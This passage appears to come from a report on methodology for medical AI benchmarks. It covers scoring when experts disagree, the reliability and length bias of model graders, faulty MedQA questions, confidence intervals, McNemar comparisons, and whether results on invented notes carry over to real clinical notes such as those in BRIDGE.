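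When experts still disagree, a majority vote hides their disagreement. If three of five doctors call a note insufficient and two would answer "iron deficiency", a majority key marks that answer wrong, just as it would if all five had called the note insufficient. Partial credit based on the experts' votes, as in a script concordance test, is fairer, but the score then depends partly on who sat on the panel.

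A safer approach is to base the main score on notes where the experts agree and to report results separately for notes where they disagree. For the disputed notes, one option is to count a response as an error only if no expert gave it. Dropping these notes would remove the cases where good judgement is hardest.

Scoring rules often change once people see the models' answers. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the original ratings and rescoring every affected response. Agreement should then be measured by applying the final rules to responses that nobody has scored.

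### How far to trust model graders

A model grader's reliability depends heavily on what it grades. For Moon's short trivia replies, the main grader agreed with human-checked labels (right, wrong or abstained) on 97% of a random sample of 240, with a kappa of 0.95. A simple word-matching program agreed on only 84%. Two of the study's conclusions changed when Moon used the program instead.

Open-ended medical answers are harder to grade. Judges agreed less closely with one another in the study by Handler and colleagues and in the study of guideline quotations, with kappas of about 0.65 to 0.79. Even judges that agree closely can share a bias. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), model judges tend to favour longer answers even when these contain errors, and often miss subtle inaccuracies. A designer can test for the length bias by grading an answer twice, once as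 written and once with harmless padding.

Clinicians should also grade a sample of answers from every model, because a grader that favours one model's style distorts a ranking more than one that is equally lenient to all models. The sample must be large enough to give a useful estimate of the grader's accuracy. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) had a physician check 100 claims labelled by a model judge. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 claims, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 83% and 94%.

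### Faulty questions and answer keys

Liu and colleagues also looked for faults in MedQA. OpenAI's o1 got 63 of the 1,273 test questions wrong, and the researchers traced each one to its original question bank. Fourteen lacked a figure needed for the answer, such as a graph of pressure and volume in the heart. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. One correction added that a baby had muscle spasms when her blood pressure was taken, which pointed to a missing piece of chromosome 22. In total, 26 of the 63 apparent errors (41%) involved faulty questions.

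Without these 26 questions, o1's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. But Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 got wrong. Other questions may be just as faulty, and removing only these 26 would give o1 an unfair advantage over a model that missed different ones. Before comparing models, a designer should check every question, or at least every question that any of the models missed.

Faulty questions are a particular problem for tests of abstention. If a model declines to answer because the figure is missing, an automatic scorer treats the question as complete and marks the abstention as needless. Neither o1 nor o3-mini explicitly flagged any of the 26 faulty questions, and GPT-5.2 flagged only a few, so the problem has probably had little effect on scores so far. The effect will grow as models get better at noticing missing information.

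Other question sets may have more errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.5% of questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on many subjects. The rate was 57% for virology, though that figure comes from a small sample.

### How many cases a ranking needs

A model that gets 17 of 30 cases right has an observed accuracy of 57%. The 95% interval, a range of true accuracies compatible with that result, runs from about 39% to 73%. These limits come from the Wilson formula, which works well for small samples:

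(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed accuracy, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. The interval narrows slowly as cases are added.

| Cases | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17 | 39–73% |
| 100 | 57 | 47–66% |
| 400 | 228 | 52–62% |
| 1,000 | 570 | 54–60% |

Many published differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance with a few dozen cases of each kind. Rare errors are even harder to measure, because a model that makes no confident errors in 30 cases could still make them in about one case in ten.

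Running each case several times does not solve this. If a model answers each of the 30 cases the same way in all ten runs, the 300 answers provide no more information about how it would handle other patients than the first 30 did. Treating all 300 as independent would shrink the interval to 51–62%, which is far too narrow. Repeated runs still show how much a model's answers vary. The designer should average the runs for each case and calculate the interval from the 30 averages. Versions of the same note with and without the ferritin result also count as one case.

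Comparing two models on the same cases can make a test more sensitive, because difficult cases are difficult for both. The comparison depends on the cases where only one model is right. Suppose the first model is right on 70 of 100 cases and the second on 60.

| Only the first model is right | Only the second model is right | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.01 |
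| 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

The scores are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that one model is better. The probabilities come from McNemar's test and show how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. Liu and colleagues used this test to compare versions of a model on the same questions, and corrected for the number of comparisons. That correction matters in a ranking because eight models make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally good, one or two pairs would probably differ significantly at the usual 5% level.

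### What invented notes say about real ones

A ranking that passes all these checks may still apply only to invented notes. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text, including hospital records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Without worked examples, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 44.8 out of 100. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) contrasts this with scores of up to 92 on medical exams and concludes that even the strongest model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

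That conclusion does not follow, because the score is an average of different measures for different tasks, not the share of tasks completed. The 47-point gap also exaggerates the effect of real clinical language, because exam questions are mostly multiple choice, while the tasks in BRIDGE include extracting terms, summarising records and assigning billing codes. More than half of the BRIDGE tasks are also not in English.

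Unfamiliar instructions probably also explain some of the gap. With five worked examples, the best score rose to 55.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first, so the ranking depends on the prompt here too. All of these models are now old. BRIDGE also mainly tests how well they process text, not whether their confidence is calibrated or whether they abstain when they should.

BRIDGE is still a good reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on tidy text will also succeed on real notes. Invented notes are better for finding out why a model fails, because the designer controls what is missing. Real notes also have abbreviations and contradictions, and some of the relevant facts are recorded elsewhere. They may also come with a different mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, which would change how often a model's usual mistakes occur.

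A direct test of transfer would use about 100 de-identified real notes. Clinicians would write the questions and answer key, then rewrite each note in plain language without adding or removing facts. The difference between a model's scores on the real and rewritten notes would show the effect of the language. Any remaining difference between the rewritten and invented notes would come from the cases. If the models ranked in the same order on all three sets, the invented notes would be reasonable for choosing between them, but only the real notes could be used to estimate how often the chosen model would err.
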